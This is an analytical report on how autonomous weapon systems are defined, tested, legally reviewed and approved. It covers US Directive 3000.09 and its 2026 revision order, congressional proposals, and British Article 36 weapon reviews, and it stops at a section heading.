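# Verifying autonomous weapons and assigning responsibility for them, from design to use

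## Autonomous weapons, their lifecycle and the people who decide

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons predate modern artificial intelligence. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. Its targets are plainly military, and civilians are mostly absent where it is used. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Aurel Sari (2026) expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting beyond such settings, to more kinds of targets and places.

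The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, gives a similar account of current use in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC says militaries typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene.

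A soldier with a rifle decides in one moment whether to fire and at whom. With an autonomous weapon, different people make parts of that decision months or years apart, and they may never see the target. Someone therefore has to establish in advance that the weapon will do what its users intend, in conditions that nobody can fully foresee. If it hits the wrong target, someone has to work out which of those people, if any, should be held responsible.

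### Types of weapon

Much of the debate uses terms from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive. The definitions here are from the 2023 text.

The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is an autonomous weapon under that text. It is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that flies around an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. A crew launches the Harpy towards a chosen area. Its software compares the radar emissions it detects with a stored library of hostile signatures. When it finds a match, the Harpy attacks the radar without anyone confirming the target.

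An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Phalanx is the standard example. It searches, tracks and fires without operator input, but its crew can cancel or suspend the firing.

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended by its makers to engage only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The American HARM missile is semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a particular air-defence radar. It steers itself towards the radar's emissions, but a person has already selected the radar.

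A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks targets for people to approve but does not attack them. Project Maven, a US programme, applies image recognition to drone video and satellite pictures to detect, classify and track objects for human analysts.

### Why the borders are disputed

HARM and Harpy both home in on radar emissions and are more similar technically than one would expect from their labels. Sari points out that a homing missile starts to resemble an autonomous weapon if the crew widens its release settings so that it may lock on to any target of a given class within a search area. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends partly on how people use it.

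The same is true of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from Just Security, an Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. This design choice and operating procedure make the Altius a semi-autonomous weapon. The label matters because a US weapon with no autonomous mode does not need the special approval from top defence officials that many autonomous weapons need.

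The term "specific target group" is another weak point. Under the directive, it covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator or the software has selected them. A UN expert group in Geneva faces much the same difficulty because its June 2026 draft excludes any system whose users determine "the specific target or group of targets".

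States and experts also disagree about very simple weapons. The ICRC treats a mine as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon, because a sensor sets it off and its user does not know who or what it will hit. The US directive excludes mines. Sari would exclude them too, because a mine typically reacts to whatever touches it and does not choose between possible targets. Britain argued in 2018 that even Phalanx only detects targets that fit its controller's parameters and does not select them by its own reasoning.

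The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support software matters most for recent wars. According to Sari, a weapon applies force directly, whereas a person must make at least one decision between a software recommendation and a strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right. Sari's distinction is easier to apply and fits the ordinary legal meaning of a weapon, but its practical value depends on what the person deciding on the strike actually does. Sari accepts that some automated processes leave the operator with little more than a recommendation to confirm, and in those cases the two kinds of system may produce much the same strikes.

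### One munition, from requirement to investigation

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) divides the life of a military AI system into nine stages. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark produced the guide with 49 specialists. The stages, which come from the standards arm of the IEEE, an engineers' association, are pre-development, research, purchase, testing, training, political and strategic decisions, operational command, tactical use, and review and retirement. Systems don't always move through them in this order. For instance, a software update can send a weapon in service back to testing.

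A hypothetical loitering munition has a camera, a small warhead and forty minutes of flying time. It searches a box its operator has drawn on a map and dives at any vehicle its software classifies as a tank. An enemy can jam its radio link.

Defence officials first decide what the munition is for, in this case destroying tanks in a desert. They work from current threat assessments and a guess about the next war. The AutoPractices Project recommends setting limits on use this early, because clear boundaries help people at later stages make meaningful choices.

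The designer turns the purpose into hardware and code, including the target profile (the stored description that the software compares with the camera's images), the time limit, the map boundary and the abort command. Designers know their components and training images well but know nothing about the village over which the munition will fly. A later software update can change the target profile, but a munition that left the factory without a heat sensor or a data recorder is unlikely to gain one once thousands are in storage. US policy also requires the weapon to be designed to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intends, and otherwise to break off or ask the operator for further input.

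Testers then fly the munition against real vehicles, decoys and jammers, and run its software through simulations. The tested conditions are the range of places, targets, weather and enemy action for which this evidence shows how the weapon behaves. Testers have to estimate how it would behave outside them. A bad result at this stage can still lead to new software or a restriction on use, but a new airframe would mean redoing much of the work.

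A military lawyer assesses whether using the munition would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires member states to make this check on new weapons. The lawyer has the design documents, the test results and a description of the intended use, but no actual attack to judge. The same Department of Defense directive also requires the US armed services to arrange legal reviews when they modify such a weapon. The lawyer can object or attach conditions, but cannot make an unpredictable recogniser predictable. In the ICRC's view, a weapon whose effects its user cannot understand or predict may be indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful in all circumstances.

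The approving official knows the munition mostly through other people's summaries, and signing means accepting some risk. The Department of Defense speaks of reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The department states that "acceptable" does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach only by never attacking anything. After the munition reaches combat units, the official can suspend or restrict it, but other people choose when and where it flies.

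The commander sets the search area, the hours and the type of target, using information that nobody had earlier, such as where the enemy was that morning, what the weather is doing and whether farmers are out in the fields. The commander uses the recogniser as supplied. US commanders must keep their use of a weapon consistent with its design, testing, certification and operator training. They can't reliably do this unless someone has told them plainly what the tests covered.

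The operator launches the munition and, while the radio link works, can watch the video and abort the attack. If jamming cuts the link, the munition continues within the limits that other people have set, and nobody can change or stop the attack in the remaining minutes.

An investigator comes last and works from wreckage, witness accounts, the launch order and whatever data the munition sent or stored. Whether the investigator can find out why the software classified a vehicle as a tank depends heavily on what the designer chose years earlier to record. The findings can change the next software version, the training and the conditions of approval, or lead officials to retire the weapon.

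### Verification, validation, testing and certification

Directive 3000.09 requires verification and validation, but its glossary defines neither. Engineers usually use "verification" to mean checking that a system meets its written specification, and "validation" to mean checking that a system that meets its specification also does what its users need in real conditions. Testing is one way to gather evidence for either. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that the system is fit for stated uses under stated conditions.

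The imagined munition shows how verification can succeed while validation fails. Suppose the specification is for flat, dry desert. The software must classify at least 95 of every 100 tanks in view as tanks, and may misclassify no more than one of every 100 other vehicles. In tests on a desert range, the munition achieves exactly these figures, so verification is complete and the engineers have fulfilled the contract.

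In the desert, a typical search area might hold 20 tanks and 20 other vehicles. The software would then flag, on average, 19 tanks and 0.2 other vehicles, so about one flagged vehicle in a hundred would be a mistake. Now the army sends the munition to a war in farmland, where the search area holds 20 tanks and 1,000 tractors, lorries and harvesters. With the same error rates as on the range, the software flags an average of 19 tanks and 10 other vehicles, so about one flagged vehicle in three is a mistake.

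The software will probably perform worse than it did in the desert tests, because mud, hedges and shadows change how vehicles look, and a harvester, like a tank, is a large machine that may run on tracks. If the software mistakes five in every hundred other vehicles for tanks instead of one, it flags 50 of them alongside the 19 tanks, and most of the munition's possible targets are civilian. More desert tests would not reveal this, because the fault is in the specification.

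A careful certificate would accurately describe the weapon as "fit for use against tanks in open desert", but it would protect people in the farmland only if the commander read and obeyed it. Validation therefore has to begin with the people who will use the weapon and the places where they expect to fight, and somebody has to repeat it when those places change. US policy calls for monitoring to identify when a change in the operational environment requires more testing.

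### Three rules for an attack

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every means of fighting, as the ICRC explains in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. Any attack must satisfy three rules.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may direct force only at fighters and military objects, and never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not launch a strike if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
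- **Precautions.** Attackers must take feasible steps to spare civilians. One of these is to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one.

Some targets suit a stored profile better than others. A tank is a military object by its nature, but a farm building is one only while soldiers use it, and camera images may not show whether they are. People are even harder to profile, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected from attack at that moment. The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons directed at people, partly for this reason.

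The rules depend on someone judging a particular target at a particular time, and lawyers disagree about when that judgment must happen if software finds the target. The ICRC holds that, before activation, commanders must satisfy themselves that every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and period in which it is active, would be lawful. They can do that only if they keep the area small, the time short and the range of targets narrow. Sari replies that the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack, so nobody can fulfil it completely at launch. For the imagined munition, the commander can determine beforehand that enemy tanks are lawful targets, but whether a particular vehicle is an enemy tank can't be determined until the camera finds it.

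Sari's account describes what happens more accurately, since nobody can verify a vehicle that nobody has found. But it has the uncomfortable implication that, if the link is down, the last part of the check depends on the recogniser, and so on the work of a designer and a tester who are far from the battlefield. The ICRC's stricter demand has a practical advantage because it applies to a person who can still refuse to launch. States have long disputed how much control people must keep after launch, mainly in the Geneva talks, where the issue is called "meaningful human control".

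### Four meanings of accountability

Suppose the munition strikes a harvester and kills two farm workers. People will call for accountability, but they may want different things.

Some want an explanation of what the camera recorded, how the software classified it, who chose the area and what that person knew. An investigator can provide this without blaming anyone, and engineers need it to prevent a repeat. Discipline is the armed forces' own response to a breach of duty, and can take the form of a reprimand, loss of command or dismissal. A commander who ignored the limits on a certificate might be disciplined even if no crime took place.

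Criminal guilt is much harder to establish, because a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person committed or contributed to a crime with the state of mind the law requires. An honest mistake about a vehicle will often not meet that standard. Compensation goes to the victims or their families, usually as money. A government can pay it without any individual being guilty, and sometimes without admitting that it broke the law.

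One case may produce any combination of the four. The families could receive money but never learn why the munition attacked, or they could receive a full technical explanation but see no one convicted. Directive 3000.09 assigns duties to officials at nearly every stage of a weapon's life, but it sets no penalties for neglecting them and provides no payments to victims. Penalties and payments have to come from military discipline, criminal law and the law on state responsibility, which have different standards of proof and different rules for deciding who is at fault.

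## The United States: two senior reviews before a weapon is fielded

Directive 3000.09 sets out who must approve an autonomous weapon in the United States, when, and on what grounds. The Department of Defense first issued it on 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that the aim was to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The 2012 text defined an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention "by a human operator". The January 2023 version dropped the word "human". Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the update, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023), and told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

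US policy requires a senior review of any autonomous weapon outside a few exempt classes. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is fielded.

### Who signs, and what they must confirm

Formal development of a major programme starts at a decision called Milestone B, when the project moves from proving its technology to engineering the weapon itself. For smaller programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review. An armed service can therefore build and fly early prototypes before any senior official has signed off. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, which includes troops taking a prototype on operations but excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

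The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, sign before formal development. They must confirm seven points:

1. The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, given how they plan to use the weapon.
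2. The weapon will complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend, and will otherwise break off or ask for further input.
3. The design and the plan for its use together account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.
4. Safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity minimise the probability and consequences of failure.
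5. Plans exist to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, to a standard that reflects the harm an unintended engagement or outside interference could do.
6. If the weapon uses AI, plans exist to follow the department's AI ethics principles.
7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees the buying and upkeep of weapons, takes the place of the research under secretary. The other two officials sign again. Their seven points are now:

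1. Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, its doctrine and its training let people exercise appropriate judgment and use it lawfully.
2. Engineers have put the safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures in place, and a monitoring regime exists to catch changes in environment, data or use that could cause failures.
3. Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.
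4. Operators and commanders have, and use, training and doctrine that explain what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do.
5. Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the status of the system and switch its functions on and off.
6. Any use of AI will be consistent with the ethics principles.
7. Lawyers have completed a legal review that is no longer preliminary.

The ethics principles date from 2020 and require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability has the most practical effect on a weapon, because it means people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

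The first list mostly concerns designs and plans, and the second mostly evidence. This order is sensible because a bad idea costs less to stop before engineering starts. But two points from the first list, the limits of time and area and the risk to bystanders, have no separate entry in the second. The directive's general policy still requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon stays within its limits. The officials who release the weapon to troops consider the risk to bystanders only indirectly, through the points on lawful use and realistic testing.

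Neither list contains a number, and the directive doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase US diplomats also defend in the Geneva talks. Two officials could therefore both follow the policy and reach opposite conclusions from the same test report. For example, the imagined munition in the previous section made far more mistakes in farmland than in the desert, but the fourteen points don't specify what error rate is too high. The Department of Defense makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so any figures have to come from that office.

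### Exemptions and waivers

Four classes of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their makers intend them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, or bases with people on them, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
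- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer that disables a drone's electronics.

Phalanx, the ship's gun that shoots down missiles, fits the second class when its crew supervises it. This exemption is easy to understand because an incoming missile leaves no time for deliberation, its identity is rarely in doubt, and the people most at risk from inaction are aboard the ship. The third class is looser. It covers the defence of machines, and its wording does not require the defence to be local or the attack to be sudden. A swarm of uncrewed boats near an enemy coast could carry weapons under this exemption, provided an operator supervised them and they fired defensively and only at equipment.

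An exempt weapon doesn't need the senior officials' signatures, but the rest of the directive still applies. The service has to test the weapon, train its operators and arrange a legal review. Procurement rules should also require officials to document why the weapon is exempt, once before formal development and once before fielding. The service that wants the weapon initially decides whether it is exempt. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on that decision, but only if the service asks.

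Weapons that are not exempt can also skip the senior reviews if they receive a waiver. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who sign off at either review may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-in-command, for one. The deputy can waive either review or both, as Breaking Defense noted in its analysis of the 2023 directive. The directive does not define urgency, set an end date for waivers or require officials to hold the missed review later. Testing and legal review are still required under other parts of the directive.

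### Two drones under the same rules

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Under it, the tank-hunting munition from the previous section needs both reviews. The munition has no earlier approval, its warhead is lethal, and it is not semi-autonomous, because nobody selects the particular tank. Neither defensive exemption applies, because it is used to attack. The operator's abort command does not exempt it, since supervision is grounds for exemption only for defensive weapons.

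In the first review, the officials would examine the map boundary, the time limit and what the munition does if jamming cuts its radio link. It continues without its operator, which the directive permits as long as it stays within the limits its commander set. The officials would also ask how the plan accounts for vehicles that are not tanks. An army that expects to fight in open desert could answer easily, and its approval would be for use there.

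A second drone could have the same airframe, camera, processor and warhead but different software. It marks possible tanks on the operator's screen, and only after the operator selects one does it steer itself into that vehicle, even if the link fails on the way. It is a semi-autonomous weapon, as the Altius is when an operator approves each attack. If it has no autonomous mode, no under secretary has to review it.

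The second drone has the same sensors as the first and much the same recognition software. It differs only in being instructed to wait, so almost nothing physically stops it from hunting alone. The directive is slightly inconsistent about such weapons. Its text requires review for any weapon that has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but the question in its flow chart is whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" in a semi-autonomous way. A drone with an autonomous mode that the army promised to leave switched off would need review under the text but might avoid it under the chart. The text is the better guide, because the chart is only there to help apply it.

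If enemy jamming then became so heavy that crews lost the video feed before they could select a target, the manufacturer might offer an update that lets the drone choose for itself. Installing it would turn an existing weapon into an autonomous one, which requires both reviews under the directive. Commanders in the field may not use or modify an exempt weapon in this way on their own authority. They would have to wait for the approvals or persuade someone in Washington to request a waiver, and they would be losing drones in the meantime.

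### Changes and testing after approval

A modified version of an approved weapon must go through both reviews again if it differs "substantially" from what the officials approved in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, or the countermeasures its makers expect from an enemy. Sending the tank-hunting munition to farmland instead of desert seems clearly to require new reviews. Retraining its recogniser to be slightly better at spotting tanks under camouflage nets is a much less clear case.

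The directive gives no measure for "substantially" and does not name the official who decides. Since the armed services submit weapons for review, they make the first judgment here as well. The directive also requires tests before fielding to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct faults and respond to new data. Frequent reprogramming means that somebody has to ask more often whether the weapon is still the one that the officials approved.

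Smaller changes still require testing. After a weapon's first round of operational tests, which try it out in realistic use, the service must collect data on it as the Pentagon's test office directs. After any later change, engineers must check that critical safety features still work. They should use simulation and other automated tools where they can, and look for new "operating states", or conditions that the system can be in. For the munition, these states might include searching, tracking, attacking, and flying without a link. Each new or revised state needs its own tests if the test office requires them.

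The directive also covers movements between states, which engineers record in a "state transition matrix". Suppose the original munition always broke off when it lost its link while tracking a vehicle, and an update lets it go straight to the attack. The update adds no new state, but the new path between two existing states removes the operator's last chance to intervene. Such a change may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. This is one of the better parts of the directive, because a small software change can alter the human role.

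The duty to monitor for changes that call for more tests depends on people who notice the change and have the money to test and the authority to insist on it. Some evidence suggests that this monitoring is patchy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample covers only ten of more than 300 projects, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, but the people running a project should still know whether anyone will monitor it.

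### The review in use

Very little is public about how the senior review has worked. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, the United States said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, from June 2026, describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive and to which weapons.

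The figure of zero has at least three possible explanations. The services may not have had an offensive autonomous weapon mature enough to submit. They may have had the technology but kept a person in the loop, partly to avoid the review, in which case the policy was working as a deterrent. Or they may have classified weapons too loosely as semi-autonomous or defensive, in which case the policy was failing. An outsider cannot tell these explanations apart without a list of the weapons that the services declared exempt.

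Since then, the pressure to field such weapons has grown. Bajak (2023) reported that Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap drones quickly, might speed up decisions on lethal autonomy. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026).

### How independent are the reviewers?

Everyone who signs is a senior department official who ultimately answers to the Secretary of Defense. The research under secretary oversees research priorities for autonomy in weapons, evaluates developmental tests (those done while engineers are still working on a weapon) and signs at the first review. The acquisition under secretary is responsible for buying weapons and signs at the second. Both know the subject well, but both have reasons to want programmes to succeed. The policy under secretary and the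 vice chairman are further from the engineering and depend more on what others tell them.

The working group that supports them includes the department's lawyers, its AI office, four parts of the Joint Staff and the operational test office. Its members must all be federal employees or serving military personnel, which excludes outside experts. This makes the review better suited to catching a careless proposal from one of the services than to resisting a secretary who has already decided he wants the weapon.

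The operational test office (the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation) is the closest thing in the system to an independent check. It judges whether new weapons work under realistic conditions before troops rely on them. Under the directive, it sets standards for realistic tests and for collecting data after fielding, and it evaluates whether the weapons under its oversight have met the testing standards. However, it does not sign off on weapons at either senior review. It approves operational test plans only for major programmes and others added to its oversight list, so it may not approve the plan for a cheap drone bought through a fast-track programme.

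According to a GAO report of June 2026, the office's oversight list in February included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, which lets the services field new equipment faster by skipping some of the usual steps. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its work on such programmes, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Most of the 110 are probably not autonomous weapons, and the directive requires realistic testing whether or not the office is involved. But when the office is not involved, the service that wants the weapon does most of the testing itself.

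In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive), roughly half its previous strength. The Pentagon's budget request in 2026 proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The unit that helps manage education on the AI ethics guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, according to NPR, and GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The department agreed with GAO that it should address the shortage but had not done so by late October.

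These cuts weaken the senior review without changing its written requirements. In the second review, officials must confirm that tests have assessed the weapon against realistic enemy action. If fewer people can plan such tests or challenge a service's account of them, the officials have less evidence for that confirmation.

### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It required an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Three months after that deadline, no new text appears to have been published, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so part of the administration's policy may remain secret in any case.

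The memorandum gives only general instructions for the rewrite. The new directive must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and the department must review it every year. The White House does not mention the senior review or "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the memorandum, so the Pentagon could keep, narrow or abolish either and still comply. The White House does stress speed, blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and telling agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

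But the memorandum also requires rigorous testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for them. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", which is a demanding standard for a recogniser trained on desert images. It also keeps commanders accountable for how they use AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the document's assurances about constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service". It is too early to say the same about weapons, because the memorandum orders both faster fielding and rigorous testing, and the new directive will have to settle which takes priority when they conflict.

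Rewriting the policy could also change which systems it covers. The Just Security proposal would update the existing definitions rather than replace them. The CSIS proposal to count targeting software as a weapon system would subject far more systems to the review, which is hard to reconcile with an order to remove barriers.

Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and an internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is to have "service-like authorities", including some over buying equipment. The 2023 directive mostly separates the organisations that develop weapons, and must submit them for review, from the commands that use them. Special Operations Command is already an exception, and a command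 built around autonomous weapons would be a much larger one. It would have to request reviews of weapons that it was in a hurry to use.

### What Congress has added

A directive is the department's own policy, so the department can change it without a vote. Congress has started to legislate on parts of the subject.

The fiscal 2026 defence authorization act, the annual law that sets military policy, added a section to the US Code that requires the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress of waivers. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces it as *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. The new section's heading refers to guidance "related to autonomy in weapon systems" in general, so the duty should survive if the directive is renumbered or reissued. It would have much less effect if the new directive required fewer reviews, because officials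 would have fewer to waive. The duty also does not cover weapons that a service has classified as exempt.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its bill for fiscal 2027, which it reported on 16 June 2026. The bill's provisions cover records of target selection and would set up a repository of incidents, including system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The 2023 directive requires weapons to use technology and data that the relevant personnel can audit, but it does not expressly require a log of each target that a weapon selects. Such a log would help an investigator learn why a munition dived at a harvester more than almost anything else in the file. Recording near misses would also help, because they are likely to be far more common than disasters and can reveal the same fault before anyone dies.

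The committee would also make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected "against adaptive adversaries", a phrase from the directive. The Arms Control Association mentions this new duty alongside the proposed two-thirds cut to the office's budget. Putting the duty into law would make it harder for the Pentagon to drop, but would not fund the testing. The same bill would prohibit using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

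None of this was law by 8 December 2026. On that day the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on its own June bill and the version the House passed on 22 July. The House also released a text, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two sides had not settled everything. Provisions often change or disappear at this stage, so the final act may differ from the June bill. One section in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) concerns standards for networked autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. These weapons are close to the defensive class that the directive exempts.

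Separate bills would write the Pentagon's own terms into law. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* defines autonomous weapon systems. Another Senate bill refers to the department's plan for responsible AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so that later Pentagon edits would not change the law's meaning.

### Speed and its costs

The argument for moving faster is that slow reviews can also get people killed. If an enemy fields drones that work under jamming and American drones do not, soldiers die while the replacements await approval. Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The new command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange" by destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones, and cheap weapons lose much of their advantage if each version needs years of review. The directive's own terms give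 this argument some force, because a change in expected enemy countermeasures can trigger a new review, and countermeasures change constantly in a drone war.

It is much less clear that the senior review has caused the delays. If no weapon had been required to undergo it by 2019, it had delayed none by then, though it may have discouraged people from proposing some. Counter-drone weapons are another reason for doubt. Hegseth issued guidance in November 2026 to reform what *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) called "historically lengthy approval processes" for buying and fielding them. Many of these weapons would be exempt from the senior review as supervised defences against materiel, so their delays must have come from ordinary procurement. The review can also already be waived in a real emergency.

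Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, made the opposing case in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians in countries that host US forces. Those countries might then withdraw the use of their bases or airspace. An enemy would therefore have a reason to cause such an incident by feeding false signals to a weapon that had gone into service too quickly to have been tested against them. This last argument is the most interesting, because a weapon that an enemy can steer into the wrong target is a military weakness as well as a humanitarian danger. Gallego gave no example of such an attack, however, and asked the department whether it had assessed the danger.

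Much of the disagreement is about which step causes the delay. Producing the evidence is slow because testers have to build realistic targets and decoys, fly the weapon against them and study the failures. Once the evidence is ready, collecting three signatures need not take long. Cutting the review would therefore save only a little time, while cutting the test office would make good evidence slower to obtain or leave officials to sign without it.

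The 2023 directive already lets a service modify a weapon without a new review if the weapon stays within the scope of its earlier approval. A service that expects frequent updates could avoid repeated reviews by asking at the start for approval over a wider range of environments, targets and countermeasures. It would first have to test the weapon across that whole range. For the tank-hunting munition, that would mean testing it over farmland before the war moved there.

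## The United Kingdom: legal weapon reviews and named officers for AI risk

The United States requires senior approval for a weapon largely based on whether it counts as autonomous, but Britain has no official definition of an autonomous weapon. A House of Lords committee called for one in December 2023. The UK Government declined in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) because it feared that others would use an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some of these weapons.

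Britain relies on two checks that apply whether or not a weapon is labelled autonomous. First, military lawyers carry out Article 36 legal reviews of new weapons. Second, the Ministry of Defence has had rules since 2024 for nearly all its AI, from personnel software to weapons. Under these rules, each use of AI gets a risk rating that determines how senior its approver must be.

### What Article 36 requires

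A state must determine whether it would be lawful to use any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The treaty prescribes no procedure for this review, creates no outside body to check the state's conclusion, and does not require the state to publish it.

The legal questions come from other treaties and customary law. Reviewers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as some do for chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind. They then ask whether the weapon is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, whether its users can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects, and whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

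A weapon can pass all these tests and still be unlawful to use in some places. For example, heavy artillery may be lawful against tanks in open country but unlawful against one building in a crowded town. The reviewer can therefore approve a weapon with limits on its use. For an autonomous weapon, the hardest question is usually whether its users can direct it at a specific target, because software does the final targeting.

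### How British lawyers carry out a review

The fullest public account of these reviews is the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016). In 2016 the reviewers were three serving military lawyers, one each from the Navy, Army and Air Force, who usually stayed for three years. They worked in the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a think tank inside the ministry but outside the three services' chains of command. This made them fairly independent of the service that wanted a weapon, though not of the ministry that was buying it. The ministry has reorganised the centre twice since 2024, according to its *Defence Futures* page, but its *UK weapon reviews* page still lists the lawyers as working there.

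The lawyers give advice at three points in a purchase:

- at Initial Gate, when the ministry commits money to developing a capability;
- at Main Gate, when it commits fully to buying a particular weapon;
- when the finished weapon enters service.

The ministry may lose a design study if a lawyer objects at Initial Gate, but it could lose the whole programme if the objection comes at the third point. One lawyer therefore follows each weapon from early on and drafts the advice. The procurement team checks that the lawyer has understood the technology, and a second lawyer reviews the advice and signs it too. The lawyers list their evidence in footnotes, including trials, live firings and computer modelling, so that later readers can see what the conclusions were based on.

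The UK Ministry of Defence's legal reviews cover sights, data links and "software used for processing target data" as well as weapons, so a program that only recommends targets needs a review. The lawyers also review new uses of old equipment. They review weapons bought from allies even if the ally has already reviewed them, because states have different legal obligations. When they decide that something such as a new radio needs no review, they record that decision.

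Urgent purchases follow a shorter process, in which the lawyers may give their first advice orally and write it up later. This is reasonable for a new mortar, whose effects are well understood, but riskier for a target recogniser if nobody has had time to study the test results. The ministry's AI ethics panel, which includes outside experts, discussed how the urgent process might need to change for AI, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024).

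### Why learning software strains the review

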